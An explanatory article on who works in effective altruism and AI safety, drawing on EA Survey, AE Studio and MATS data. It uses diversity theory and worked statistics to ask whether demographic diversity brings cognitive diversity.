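# Cognitive and demographic diversity in AI safety and effective altruism research

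## Who works in effective altruism and AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a social movement that took shape around 2010. Its members, often called EAs, use evidence and careful reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good, and then try to do it. Some give away a share of their income, and others choose a career for its effects on the world. Their causes range from malaria and factory farming to the risk of human extinction. AI safety researchers look for ways to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities, study their inner workings, or work on policy and governance.

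Critics say that people in both effective altruism and AI safety come from too narrow a range of backgrounds and think too much alike. It is hard to tell whether the two complaints are closely related. It is easier to establish who these people are, although the survey results are less certain than their decimal places suggest.

### How the two communities overlap

EA and AI safety share a good deal of funding. In early 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed both communities. It described the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as a key funder that rated the risk of human extinction as far more important than EAs in general did.

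They also share a way in. MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers for about three months. MATS recruits on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and reported there that it had supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, with more than 100 mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. By MATS's own account, 75% of the people who went through it before 2026 now work in the field. In winter 2023-24 its fellows could attend a workshop on preparing for EA Global, the movement's conference series. One of the organisers of MATS suggested at the time that some governance researchers might be keeping away because of the programme's ties to Berkeley's longtermist and rationalist scene. (Longtermists hold that effects on the far future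 matter a great deal; rationalists, in this sense, are the people around the website LessWrong.)

Still, many EAs have little to do with AI. EAs in AE Studio's survey rated global health, animal welfare and effective giving as more promising than work on AI risk, though they expected other EAs to rank AI risk first. In Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025), which uses 2024 data, involvement in the movement was by far the strongest predictor of how respondents rated causes. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk higher than less engaged ones did.

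Conversely, people can work on AI safety without any tie to EA. An informal count in September 2025 put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. It included only organisations its compiler could identify as doing safety work, and an academic in the field objected that many researchers do such work without calling it AI safety. Those researchers are also the least likely to see questionnaires circulated on EA websites, which affects nearly every figure below.

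### The EA Survey

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs the *Effective Altruism Survey*, which began in 2014 as a project of Rethink Charity. The 2024 edition had 2,078 respondents. Of those who gave their gender, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, and 4.9% were non-binary or described themselves in another way. Three quarters were white and 10.3% were Asian. The median age was 31. 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre, and 4.5% on the right or centre-right, while 7.3% identified as libertarian.

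Among the 1,652 respondents who named a university, almost 30% had attended one in the world's top 25 and almost 80% one in the top 200. Rethink Priorities attributes this partly to where the movement has done its outreach and partly to many of these universities being in English-speaking countries. About a third of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom, and 32% elsewhere in Europe. About 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries.

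In 2014, 75.9% of respondents were men and 22.5% were women, and their median age was 25. Results from later surveys follow.

| Survey year | Men | Women | White | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 88.5% | 27 |
| 2018 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 83.4% | 28 |
| 2019 | 70.2% | 27.5% | 80.5% | 28 |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 81.5% | 27 |
| 2022 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 78.0% | 29 |
| 2024 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 75.0% | 31 |

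The share of men among survey respondents fell in the first few years and has since stayed between 66% and 71%. The share of white respondents has dropped by more than 13 points since 2017, with only one small reversal, while the gender balance has hardly changed over that period.

The three-point fall in the share of women between 2022 and 2024 is hard to interpret because far fewer people took the later survey. The number who stated a gender fell from 3,245 to 1,916, with the count of men dropping by 39% and the count of women by 47%. Women may have left the movement faster than men, or they may only have become less willing to take the survey. It is similarly unclear why people who joined EA recently include more women than those who joined long ago. EA may have become better at recruiting women, or women may leave sooner, and a survey of people who are still involved can't distinguish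 between the two.

Political labels have also shifted within the left, which the headline figure of 70% does not show. Rethink Priorities tracked some respondents from 2022 to 2024. Of the 228 who called themselves left in 2022 and gave a political view in 2024, 27% had moved to centre-left.

None of these figures comes from a random sample, because nobody has a list of effective altruists to draw one from, and no analysis of the answers can fix that. Rethink Priorities says it cannot tell how representative its respondents are, because no one knows the true make-up of the community. It suspects that less engaged people are less likely to reply. The published confidence interval for the share of men in 2024, 66.7% to 70.9%, accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, not for differences in who saw the survey and who finished it.

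### The AE Studio surveys

No survey of alignment researchers is this large. AE Studio's two surveys in early 2024 reached about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 EAs who did no technical alignment work. The company found nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and it promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible reply. The alignment researchers varied in seniority, and 18% said they led or helped lead an organisation in the field. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from non-profits, training programmes and a few universities.

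The alignment sample was 84% male and mostly under 30, while the EA sample was 60% male and mostly over 30. About 55% of the alignment researchers described themselves as progressive to some extent, compared with about 80% of the EAs. Only four alignment researchers and two EAs described themselves as conservative.

AE Studio also writes that men outnumbered women by almost 9 to 1 in the alignment sample. With 84% men, the ratio would be only a little over 5 to 1 if everyone else were a woman, but some respondents may have given another answer or none. Together, the two figures imply that about 9% were women and some 7% were in neither group. In a sample of 125, that is roughly 105 men, a dozen women and eight others. Similarly, the EA figures of 60% men and a ratio of about 2 to 1 leave room for 30% women and 10% others.

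The sample had 105 men and 12 women, an imbalance that chance could not plausibly produce from an evenly split population. But 12 women are a poor basis for more detailed findings, such as the differences in opinion between male and female researchers that AE Studio also reports. The sample has the same weakness as the EA Survey, but more severely, because researchers who never read LessWrong or the EA Forum had almost no chance of being included.

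AE Studio's EA sample was 60% men, compared with close to 69% in the EA Survey of the same year. The difference gives some idea of how much recruitment methods can affect these estimates. Part of it may exist because AE Studio excluded technical alignment researchers, a heavily male group, from this sample.

### From applicant to mentor at MATS

Data from MATS cover people at several career stages. Its winter 2023-24 programme had 4.6 men for every woman among applicants, 4 among admitted scholars and 12 among their mentors. Among applicants for the following summer, the ratio fell to 2.6.

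These ratios come from small groups. MATS received 429 applications that winter and accepted 63 scholars. It lists 23 mentors in one place and gives their number as 20 in another. A ratio of 4 among the scholars means about 13 women, two more than the 11 expected from the applicants' ratio. A ratio near 12 among the mentors means one or two women. With 23 mentors, two women would make the ratio 10.5 and three would make it 6.7, so one more female mentor would have cut the figure by more than a third.

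MATS draws its mentors from a different pool than its applicants, so the rise from 4.6 to 12 does not show women dropping out between applicant and mentor. The mentors that winter were already established researchers, seven of whom had mentored for MATS before, and the programme's executive team picked them from people who had put themselves forward. For the winter of 2024-25, MATS appointed advisors to choose the mentors, in what it described as a "chain of trust".

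The comparison does show that the mentors of early 2024 included a larger share of men than the newcomers they taught. The reason is not known. The field may have had a larger share of men when the mentors entered it, in which case the gap should shrink as newer entrants gain experience. If women instead left before they became senior, the gap will not shrink. It is also possible that there were suitable women whom nobody asked to mentor, or who declined. Distinguishing between these explanations would require following the same people for years.

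The step from applicant to scholar is different because it follows the same people through a decision. Later data allow a closer look at this step. MATS (2026) is an unsigned set of analyses of the programme's own application records, dated 10 May 2026. One of them, *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, gives the number of men and women who applied to each of four cohorts and the number who passed the mentors' bar for admission, using a proxy for passing in the first two cohorts. The ratios in the table are calculated from these counts.

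| Cohort | Applicants (men / women) | Men per woman | Passed the bar (men / women) | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024-25 | 377 / 126 | 3.0 | 31 / 14 | 2.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 597 / 228 | 2.6 | 42 / 12 | 3.5 |
| Winter 2025-26 | 484 / 205 | 2.4 | 45 / 21 | 2.1 |
| Summer 2026 | 918 / 430 | 2.1 | 76 / 30 | 2.5 |

The ratio among applicants falls in every cohort. The ratio among those who passed fluctuates, as one would expect when only 12 to 30 women passed each time. Women passed at a higher rate than men in both winter cohorts and at a lower rate in both summer cohorts. Across the four cohorts, 8.2% of the men and 7.8% of the women passed, a negligible difference. On this evidence, the mentors' choices did little to change the gender balance of the applicant pool.

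MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 5,838 completed applications for these four cohorts but gender counts for only 3,435 people, so about 41% of applicants have no recorded gender. If men left the question blank more often than women, the true pool was more male than the table suggests. The analysis is also less reliable than the counts. The stated reason for omitting summer 2024 is that MATS collected no demographic data for that cohort, but MATS had itself published the ratio of 2.6 for that summer's applicants. The commentary also describes the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree as growing, while the table beside it shows a fall from 44% to 35%.

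MATS draws no firm conclusions from its data on ethnicity because the groups are small and many applicants to the winter 2025-26 cohort have no recorded race.

### The wider AI workforce

The AI workforce has far more men than women, and AI safety recruits from it, so a similar imbalance in AI safety is to be expected. How much of the imbalance this explains depends on which part of the AI workforce is used for comparison.

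*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study of public professional profiles in which women made up 22% of the AI workforce. According to LinkedIn data reported by the World Economic Forum (2025), women made up 29.4% of people who listed AI engineering skills in 2025, up from 23.5% in 2018. In the United States, according to statistics compiled by WomenTech Network, women were 34.3% of AI professionals on LinkedIn in 2025. They were only 26% of the people who started AI jobs that year, compared with half of those hired into other jobs.

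About 9% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's sample were women, less than half the lowest figure for the AI workforce. Women made up about 18% of MATS applicants in winter 2023-24, which is closer to that figure. By summer 2026 they were 31% of applicants with a recorded gender, which is within the range for AI professionals generally. These are different groups of people, and not all applicants go on to work in the field, so the figures don't establish that the field itself has changed as fast as the applicant pool.

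Women are scarce among senior AI leaders outside AI safety, as they are among mentors. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that women make up 15% of senior executives in AI, and CIO Dive cites a LinkedIn study of 27 countries that found women held 13% of the top AI leadership posts at AI companies. One or two women among about 20 mentors is a lower share, but with so few mentors the difference could easily be due to chance.

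## What demographic and cognitive diversity mean

The gender ratios among applicants and mentors are evidence about who does the research, but not about whether those people think alike. Looking for evidence on that question first requires a definition of "thinking alike."

Researchers who study organisations usually treat diversity as a property of groups. In *What's the Difference?*, Harrison and Klein (2007) define it as the way differences in a common attribute, such as age, pay or an attitude, are distributed among a group's members. On this definition, a group is diverse only with respect to a particular attribute, so it can be diverse in age and uniform in everything else.

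Demographic diversity is variety in gender, ethnicity, age, nationality, class and similar social categories. Cognitive diversity is variety in what a group's members know, how they represent a problem, which methods they try and what they believe. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, makes nearly the same distinction in an interview for Michigan Alumnus' *Office Hours*, but calls demographic diversity "identity diversity".

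Researchers draw the line between demographic and cognitive diversity in different places. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pools many studies, classes level of education as cognitive. It puts tenure, meaning time in a job or team, in a third group called job-related diversity. Harrison and Klein list both education and tenure as demographic variables. A finding about "demographic diversity" may therefore concern different traits in different papers.

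In *Diversity is Diverse*, the psychologist Jussim (2022) distinguishes a broad meaning of "diversity", variety of any kind, from a narrow one, the inclusion of people from different ethnic backgrounds, genders and similar groups. An all-male team of engineers becomes more diverse in both senses if it hires a female engineer, but only in the broad sense if it hires a male philosopher. Jussim warns that people who promise the broad kind and deliver the narrow kind can fairly be thought deceptive. He makes this point in a polemic against a 2020 paper on racial inequality in psychology, but it holds whichever side of that dispute one takes. Likewise, an organisation criticised for employing few women does not answer the criticism by listing its staff's degrees.

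### The parts of cognitive diversity

Suppose a team wants to find out why a language model gives false answers about medicines. A pharmacist on the team will recognise errors that a programmer would miss, which is a difference in knowledge. Team members may also represent the problem differently. One might attribute the errors to gaps in the training data and sort them by drug, while another suspects the wording of the questions and sorts them by phrasing.

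Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls such representations "perspectives" and argues that they matter because they determine which things are next to each other. In his example, a cook with a bland soup reaches for the cumin, notices the curry powder beside it and uses that instead. If the cook had arranged the spices by colour, the jar beside the cumin might have been cinnamon. Similarly, a researcher who has sorted errors by drug will notice different patterns from one who has sorted them by phrasing.

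Methods, which Page calls heuristics, are the steps people take to look for a solution. One member of the team might examine the model's internal workings while another rewrites the questions and compares the answers. Beliefs are what people take to be true, including what they expect to happen. Team members may disagree, for example, about whether a larger model will make fewer errors of this kind.

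Values need separate treatment because they determine what counts as a solution. Two grantmakers might disagree over whether to fund malaria nets or AI safety research. If both want to save as many lives as possible and differ only over how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, their disagreement is about beliefs. Both would welcome a better estimate, and it might bring them to agree. But if one cares much less about people who will live centuries from now, they could agree on every probability and still want to fund different things.

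Harrison and Klein quote a definition of value diversity as disagreement over what a group's real task, goal or mission should be. A team with that problem gains little from having more ideas, since its members will not agree on which ideas are good. Formal models of diverse problem-solvers generally leave this problem out by assuming that everyone has the same goal. In *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018) cite the philosopher Helen Longino, who argues that diverse values make unjustified assumptions less likely to escape scrutiny. Critics outside a team can provide this benefit, since they can expose a bad assumption without sharing the goals of the people who made it.

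### Ability, disagreement, discipline and neurodiversity

Cognitive diversity is different from variation in ability. Page describes ability as a property of individuals and diversity as a property of groups. Two programmers who try the same fixes in the same order may differ greatly in speed, but the slower one is unlikely to find anything the faster one missed. Two equally good programmers who try different fixes are cognitively diverse.

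Open disagreement is not a reliable sign of cognitive diversity. People can argue for hours about a number they all calculated the same way. They can also think very differently and never find out, because some defer to a senior colleague or the subject doesn't come up. Harrison and Klein mention research on "unshared information" suggesting that group members whose knowledge partly overlaps may fail to discuss what only a few of them know.

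Academic discipline is a proxy, an easily observed trait used in place of one that is hard to observe. Page reasons that someone with a computer science degree probably knows more programming heuristics than someone with a biology degree. This is a reasonable guess, but some biologists write code full-time. Two economists from rival schools of thought may also share fewer assumptions than an economist and a physicist who both build mathematical models.

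Neurodiversity is variation in how people's brains work, and discussions of it usually focus on conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia. Although the term sounds similar to "cognitive diversity", employers may record neurodiversity much as they record demographic categories. Animal Charity Evaluators' *2024 Staff Diversity Survey Results*, for instance, lists neurodivergence alongside gender, disability and age. Being autistic or being sixty may well affect how someone approaches a problem, but no one can tell from either category which method that person will try.

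### Separation, variety and disparity

By 2007, research on diversity in organisations had produced mostly weak and inconsistent findings. Harrison and Klein argue that this was partly because researchers had failed to distinguish three kinds of difference, which they illustrate with three imagined eight-person teams studying how patients experience hospital treatment. In the first team, half the members revere descriptive, interpretive research and the other half disparage it, which Harrison and Klein call separation. The second team consists of a psychologist, an engineer, an economist, a sociologist, an anthropologist, a linguist, a hospital administrator and a doctor, which they call variety. The third consists of a renowned professor and seven novices, which they call disparity.

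| Kind | What differs | Greatest when | Usual prediction | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Position on a scale of opinion, belief or value | Half the group is at each extreme | More conflict, less cohesion | Standard deviation |
| Variety | Category of knowledge or experience | Everyone is in a different category | More creativity, better decisions | Blau index |
| Disparity | Share of something valued, such as pay or status | One person has everything | More competition, less input from members | Coefficient of variation |

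The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. The standard deviation reflects how far members typically are from the group's average, and the coefficient of variation divides that figure by the average. Harrison and Klein imagine two teams whose members are equally spread out in their commitment to deadlines, each with a standard deviation of 10. If average commitment is 40 in one team and 20 in the other, the coefficients of variation are 0.25 and 0.5. A researcher who used them to measure separation would wrongly conclude that the less committed team was twice as divided. According to a 1998 review that Harrison and Klein cite, the coefficient of variation was the most widely used index in the field.

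Demographic traits are especially hard to classify because the same trait can involve any of the three kinds of diversity. A researcher who expects men and women to hold opposing views about how a group should work treats gender as separation. One who expects them to know different things treats it as variety, and one who is interested in their unequal power treats it as disparity. At MATS in winter 2023-24, men were a larger majority among the mentors than among the scholars, so a study of that cohort that treated gender purely as variety would have missed its partial link to rank.

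Harrison and Klein think the right way to interpret a trait such as age depends on the group's purpose and on what the trait means to its members. On a committee that advises on retirement benefits, age may divide people by self-interest. Among programmers repairing an old computer system, people of different ages may know different programming styles. In an orchestra, age may confer status.

### Equal shares, matching a population and departing from a norm

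People who agree on which trait to consider can still disagree about what makes a group diverse. Steel and colleagues distinguish three standards. Under the egalitarian standard, a group is more diverse the more evenly its members are spread across the categories. Under the representative standard, it is more diverse the more closely it resembles some reference population. Under the normic standard, it is more diverse the fewer of its members belong to the category that people regard as the norm.

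Their example is the 2017 celebration of Vaisakhi, a Sikh festival, in Vancouver. About 50,000 people attended, most of them Sikhs. The crowd had almost no religious diversity by the egalitarian standard but a great deal by the normic standard, since the norm in Canada is Christian. It was also diverse by the representative standard if the main Sikh sects in North America were there in proportion to their size.

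By the representative standard, how diverse the respondents to the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey are depends on the reference population. Women's share of respondents is far below their share of the general population but within the range of estimates for the AI workforce. By the normic standard, with men as the norm, 31.2% of respondents who gave their gender depart from the norm, and diversity would keep rising until there were no men. The phrase "diverse candidate" has a meaning only under the normic standard, because the other two standards apply only to groups.

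Jussim disagrees with the 2020 paper partly over which population journal editors should be compared with. Roberts and colleagues had objected that 83% of the editors of several psychology journals between 1974 and 2018 were white. Jussim replies that the white share of the US population was nearly 90% in the 1970s and did not fall below 83% until 1995, and he concludes that the editors were roughly representative. He may be right about that comparison, but someone who thought the editors should be compared with the world's population would reach a different conclusion.

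Each standard tends to go with a different reason for wanting diversity. Those who hope that a wider range of ideas will produce better solutions usually have the egalitarian standard in mind. A citizens' panel may need to be representative for its advice to have democratic legitimacy. Steel and colleagues connect the normic standard with standpoint epistemology, the view that members of marginalised groups are more likely to understand unjust power structures accurately. On that view, a panel of women would probably produce better proposals on sexual harassment in a male-dominated field than a panel of white men, even though an all-female panel has no gender diversity by the egalitarian standard.

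### The Blau index

The Blau index is the most common measure of egalitarian diversity, which is the same thing as Harrison and Klein's variety. To calculate it, one squares each category's share of the group, adds up the squares and subtracts the total from 1. The shares in the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey were 0.688 for men, 0.263 for women and 0.049 for everyone else who gave their gender:

1 − (0.688² + 0.263² + 0.049²) = 1 − (0.4733 + 0.0692 + 0.0024) ≈ 0.455

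Two of these respondents picked at random would have about a 45.5% chance of belonging to different categories. The index is 0 when everyone is in the same category. With three categories, its maximum is two thirds, reached when each category has a third of the group.

If women were 68.8% of respondents and men 26.3%, the index would still be 0.455, because it depends only on the sizes of the shares and not on which group has which share. It therefore can't show whether men in particular dominate a field.

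This symmetry also affects what researchers can infer from their data. Steel and colleagues discuss a literature review by Joshi and Roh, who found that greater gender diversity was more likely to have negative effects, such as discord, in mainly male settings than in balanced ones. Joshi and Roh took this as support for a general claim about balanced and unbalanced groups, which implies that a few men joining a mainly female group would cause similar trouble. But the data did not show whether the discord came from the imbalance or from the dominance of men.

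The index also depends on the choice of categories. The 4.9% in the calculation combines 4% who were non-binary and 0.9% who described themselves in another way. Counting these groups separately raises the index only from 0.455 to 0.456, but it raises the maximum from two thirds to three quarters. To compare traits with different numbers of categories, researchers often divide the index by its maximum. With the groups separated, this adjusted score falls from 0.68 to 0.61 for the same respondents.

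### Why cognitive diversity is harder to measure

To use the Blau index, a researcher needs a list of non-overlapping categories and a way to put each person into one of them. Nobody has such a list for representations or methods. Most people use several methods, and some methods are more alike than others. Two statisticians who prefer different tests differ less than a statistician and an ethnographer do, but a simple count of categories would be the same for both pairs. The relevant differences also depend on the task. In Page's example, engineers trying to reduce fuel consumption would benefit from considering the weight of a car's parts, but would gain nothing from a colleague who thought about their colour.

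Computer models avoid these problems because the modeller specifies each problem-solver's methods. In a model by Lu Hong and Page, each agent has an ordered list of heuristics, so one can measure how much any two lists overlap. But Page notes that recruiters can't see a real applicant's perspectives or heuristics, so they rely on interviews, tests, references and samples of past work.

There is no agreed definition of cognitive diversity to measure against. *Cognitive diversity, defined*, a page on a personal website, compares more than 60 definitions from scientific papers and web articles and finds none in consistent use. The comparison is informal, but its conclusion agrees with a 2015 academic review by Abby Mello and Joan Rentsch. The problem may extend beyond cognitive diversity. *Measurement of Work Group Diversity* (Dawson, 2011) remarks that researchers had paid relatively little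 attention to defining or measuring group diversity of any kind.

In practice, researchers measure cognitive diversity indirectly. Degrees and job histories are easy to collect and fit the Blau index, but they are only proxies for how people think. Questionnaires can record personality, values or beliefs. Some cover problem-solving style, such as whether a person prefers to refine an existing approach or look for a new one. People's stated preferences may differ from what they do when they are stuck.

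A questionnaire can also be too coarse. One reader of the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey complained that a single left-right question hides much of the community's variety in political belief. Rethink Priorities agreed that more detail on political and moral views would be very interesting, but said that space was limited. Even a detailed measure of political belief would not show which methods people use in their research. The meta-analysis by Wallrich and colleagues has a similar limitation, since its examples of cognitive diversity are personality traits and level of education. A team could vary widely in both and still approach a research problem in only one way.

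### Four imagined teams

Four teams of four people set out to explain the language model's false answers about medicines. The table gives each team's Blau index for gender, nationality and discipline. For a team of four, the index is 0.5 when members are split evenly between two categories and 0.75 when each member is in a different category.

| Team | Members | Gender | Nationality | Discipline |
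|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four British men who studied machine learning under the same supervisors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Two men and two women, from Brazil, India, Kenya and Poland, who studied machine learning under the same supervisors | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | Four British men of similar age and class: a machine-learning researcher, a pharmacist, a linguist and a psychologist | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| D | Two men and two women, from the same four countries as team B and the same four disciplines as team C | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

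Team A's members are alike in both respects, at least by these measures. If they were four British women, all three indices would still be 0, but the team's gender diversity would rise from the minimum to the maximum under the normic standard with men as the norm.

Team B is demographically diverse, but its members may well all begin with the same experiment because they learned the same methods from the same people. They still differ cognitively. Between them they can probably read the model's answers in several languages, and they might notice that it makes more errors in some than in others. The discipline index does not count knowledge of languages, which matters a good deal for this task but would matter very little for proving a theorem.

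The members of team C look demographically alike but have expertise in four different fields. The pharmacist will spot a wrong dose and the linguist an ambiguous question, but it may not occur to any of them to check medicines that go by different names abroad. They may also want different things from the project. The machine-learning researcher might insist on finding a mechanism inside the model, while the pharmacist might be satisfied with a list of the dangerous errors. They would have to agree on a goal before their range of knowledge helped them much.

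Team D has the widest range in the table, but the table does not show rank. If the machine-learning researcher is a professor and the other three depend on her for their next contract, the team also has a great deal of disparity, and the pharmacist may hesitate to tell her that she has misread a dose.

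## When background predicts how people think

A team from Brazil, India, Kenya and Poland will probably know several languages, even if the recruiter never asked about them, because nationality is a proxy for language. Many people who want more demographic diversity in research generalize this argument. Recruiters can't see how applicants think, but they can find out their gender, nationality or class, and choosing people who differ in these ways may bring in different ideas.

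The proxy argument runs as follows:

1. People in different social positions have different experiences.
2. People's experiences shape what they know, what they take for granted and which questions occur to them.
3. A demographically mixed group will therefore think more variously than a uniform one.

Few people dispute the two premises, but the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because they leave open how much difference social position makes. If people within each group already differ a great deal, mixing the groups may add little. Professions may also select people who resemble each other, which would remove the differences between groups. Any differences that remain may not affect the work. One commenter on the EA Forum could easily see how researchers' backgrounds might affect the study of who suffers from food and water shortages, but found it hard to see how they would affect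 research on melting polar ice.

Peters notes in *Hidden Figures* that philosophers and social scientists have also proposed benefits of demographic diversity that don't require people to think differently. Those benefits would not support the proxy argument.

### Standpoint theory and criticism from other viewpoints

Feminist philosophers developed standpoint theory in the 1970s and 1980s to explain how social position might affect knowledge. Sandra Harding argued that people in powerful positions seldom have reason to question assumptions that suit them. She advised researchers to begin from the lives of people with less power, and to examine their own background assumptions as critically as their evidence. She called this "strong objectivity". Researchers in powerful positions can follow this advice too, so it is as much about method as about hiring.

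Alison Wylie, a philosopher of archaeology, defended a cautious version of the theory in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003). She rejected two claims that critics often attribute to standpoint theorists: that everyone in a social group thinks alike, and that oppressed people automatically know better. She kept the claim that some people are well placed to notice what others miss. A domestic worker, for instance, has to understand her employers' world as well as her own, while her employers can get by without understanding hers. Whether she knows more than they do depends on the subject and on whether she has had the chance to reflect on what she has seen.

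Rolin, Koskinen and colleagues likewise write in their 2023 overview of this literature, *Social and cognitive diversity in science*, that demographic diversity sometimes produces cognitive diversity, but not automatically. They cite the philosopher Carla Fehr, who points out that developing a new approach from one's own experience takes work that colleagues and institutions often fail to reward. Justifying an unfamiliar approach also takes more effort than joining an established research programme. A researcher whose background might have suggested a new question can therefore reasonably decide to work on an established one.

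In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Helen Longino argues that objectivity belongs to communities rather than to individuals, because people rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares. For example, anthropologists who believed that men's hunting had driven human evolution interpreted early humans' chipped stone tools as hunting equipment. Others, many of them women, proposed that women had used the stones to gather and prepare plants. The stones fitted both accounts, but how much the first depended on an assumption became clear only after the second was proposed.

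Longino argues that this benefit depends on critics having somewhere to publish, colleagues responding to what they write, and both sides sharing some standards. Rolin and colleagues note that she also thinks criticism works better when members of a community have equal intellectual authority. Her example shows that newcomers from a different social group can expose a hidden assumption, but not how often they do, since philosophers remember the case because the newcomers exposed one.

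### Variation within groups

The main objection to the proxy argument is that people within any social group differ widely. A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that psychologists measure some trait, such as willingness to take risks, in two groups of equal size. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the second group's average is half a standard deviation higher, a gap that psychologists conventionally call medium. Each group's average is then 0.25 away from the overall average. The variance between the groups is 0.25², or 0.0625, and the variance within them is 1. Group membership therefore explains this share of the total:

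0.0625 / (1 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.059

A gap of half a standard deviation between two equally sized groups accounts for about 6% of the variance in scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24. The other 94% is variation among people in the same group. A random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the lower-scoring group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. A team drawn evenly from both groups would have only slightly more varied scores, on average, than a team drawn from one, because the standard deviation is 1.03 in the mixed population and 1 within each group. Group membership explains even less when one group is a small minority. In a field with 10% women, the same gap between men and women would account for about 2% of the variance.

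Groups may differ on many traits at once. If two groups differed by half a standard deviation on each of ten unrelated traits, someone who saw all ten scores could guess a person's group correctly about 79% of the time, compared with 60% from one score. Group membership would still explain only 6% of the variance in each trait. Similarly, men's and women's answers to a long questionnaire could be easy to tell apart even though most of the variation was among people of the same sex.

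The objection is weaker for knowledge, because a team often needs only one member who knows a given fact. Suppose that 20% of people in one group and 2% in another know that a certain medicine has a different name abroad. Group membership explains only about 8% of the variance in who knows this. Yet a team of four from the second group has about an 8% chance of including someone who knows, while a team with two people from each group has a 39% chance.

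A team drawn entirely from the first group would have an even better chance, 59%, so the advantage here comes from the knowledge rather than from mixing the groups. Mixing helps when each group tends to know things the other doesn't. If the recruiter already knew that the medicine's foreign name mattered, asking each applicant about it would be more efficient.

### What selection does to group differences

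These figures describe random samples from whole populations, but nobody recruits researchers at random. A selection filter is any step, such as advertising, hiring or self-selection, that admits people with some traits more readily than others. Suppose a research programme recruits from the same two groups and admits only people who score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the first group's average.

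| | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before selection | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share admitted | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2 points |
| Average among entrants | 1.94 | 2.03 | 0.09 |

The gap shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.09 because high scores are rare in both groups, so most entrants from either group are only a little above the threshold. The entrants also vary less than the populations they came from, so the remaining gap is about a fifth of the entrants' own standard deviation. Even so, group membership explains less than 1% of the variance among entrants.

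The filter has a much larger effect on how many people enter from each group. From an evenly split pool, about 70% of entrants would come from the second group. Entrants from the first group would be nearly the same as the rest on the trait that determined admission, though an observer who saw the imbalance might expect them to think differently.

A commenter on the EA Forum made this point informally. African Americans are more likely than Americans in general to have experienced poverty, but the commenter expected a much smaller difference among lawyers, because having been poor makes it harder to become a lawyer.

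If groups differ in a trait that is uncorrelated with the traits the filter selects on, their entrants will differ in it by the same amount. For example, if the programme uses a mathematics test and the groups differ by half a standard deviation in a trait unrelated to mathematical ability, their entrants will also differ by half a standard deviation in that trait.

Selection by a mathematics test can widen or narrow the gap between two groups in a correlated trait. In this example, the trait has a correlation of 0.5 with mathematics within each group, and the second group has the higher average in mathematics. If the second group also has the higher average on the trait, the gap in that trait shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.29. If the first group has the higher average on the trait, the gap grows to about 0.71. The first group's entrants had to be further above their own group's average to pass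 the test, so they are also further above it on any trait that correlates with mathematical ability.

Predicting whether men and women in AI safety will think differently therefore requires knowing what the field selects for. Training programmes select for technical skill and probably also for concern about catastrophic risk, since people without that concern have little reason to apply. The men and women who get in should be fairly similar in both respects, even if men and women in general differ. They could still differ in other ways, such as what they know about how people outside the field use AI systems.

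Men and women may already differ very little by the time they apply. MATS mentors passed men and women at almost equal rates. If their decisions worked like the threshold in the example, those rates would imply a gap of only about 0.03 standard deviations in whatever the mentors were looking for.

### Gender differences among alignment researchers

AE Studio's 2024 survey is the most direct evidence on whether male and female alignment researchers disagree about alignment. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as fundamentally about controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. Women were also slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or a similar subject, and more likely to want the field to become more multidisciplinary.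 More than 55% of all respondents agreed to some extent that it should.

AE Studio describes these as "meaningfully different views" on key questions and suggests recruiting more well-qualified women partly for this reason. But its text does not give the size of the differences or the result of any statistical test, and shows the comparison only in a chart. With only about 12 women and 105 men in the sample, the standard error of the difference between their averages, in standard deviations, is

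√(1/12 + 1/105) ≈ 0.30

With a sample of this size, an observed difference would have to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A real difference of 0.5 would reach significance in fewer than four out of ten surveys. Differences that could fairly be called "slight" are probably smaller than that, and if so, this sample can't distinguish them from chance.

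AE Studio also made many comparisons in what it calls an exploratory project. Besides comparing men with women, it compared leaders of organisations with other researchers, and people in urban or semi-urban areas with people elsewhere. If someone makes 20 independent comparisons between groups that don't differ, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level. The anonymised answers are public, in a code repository called *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can check the gender comparisons.

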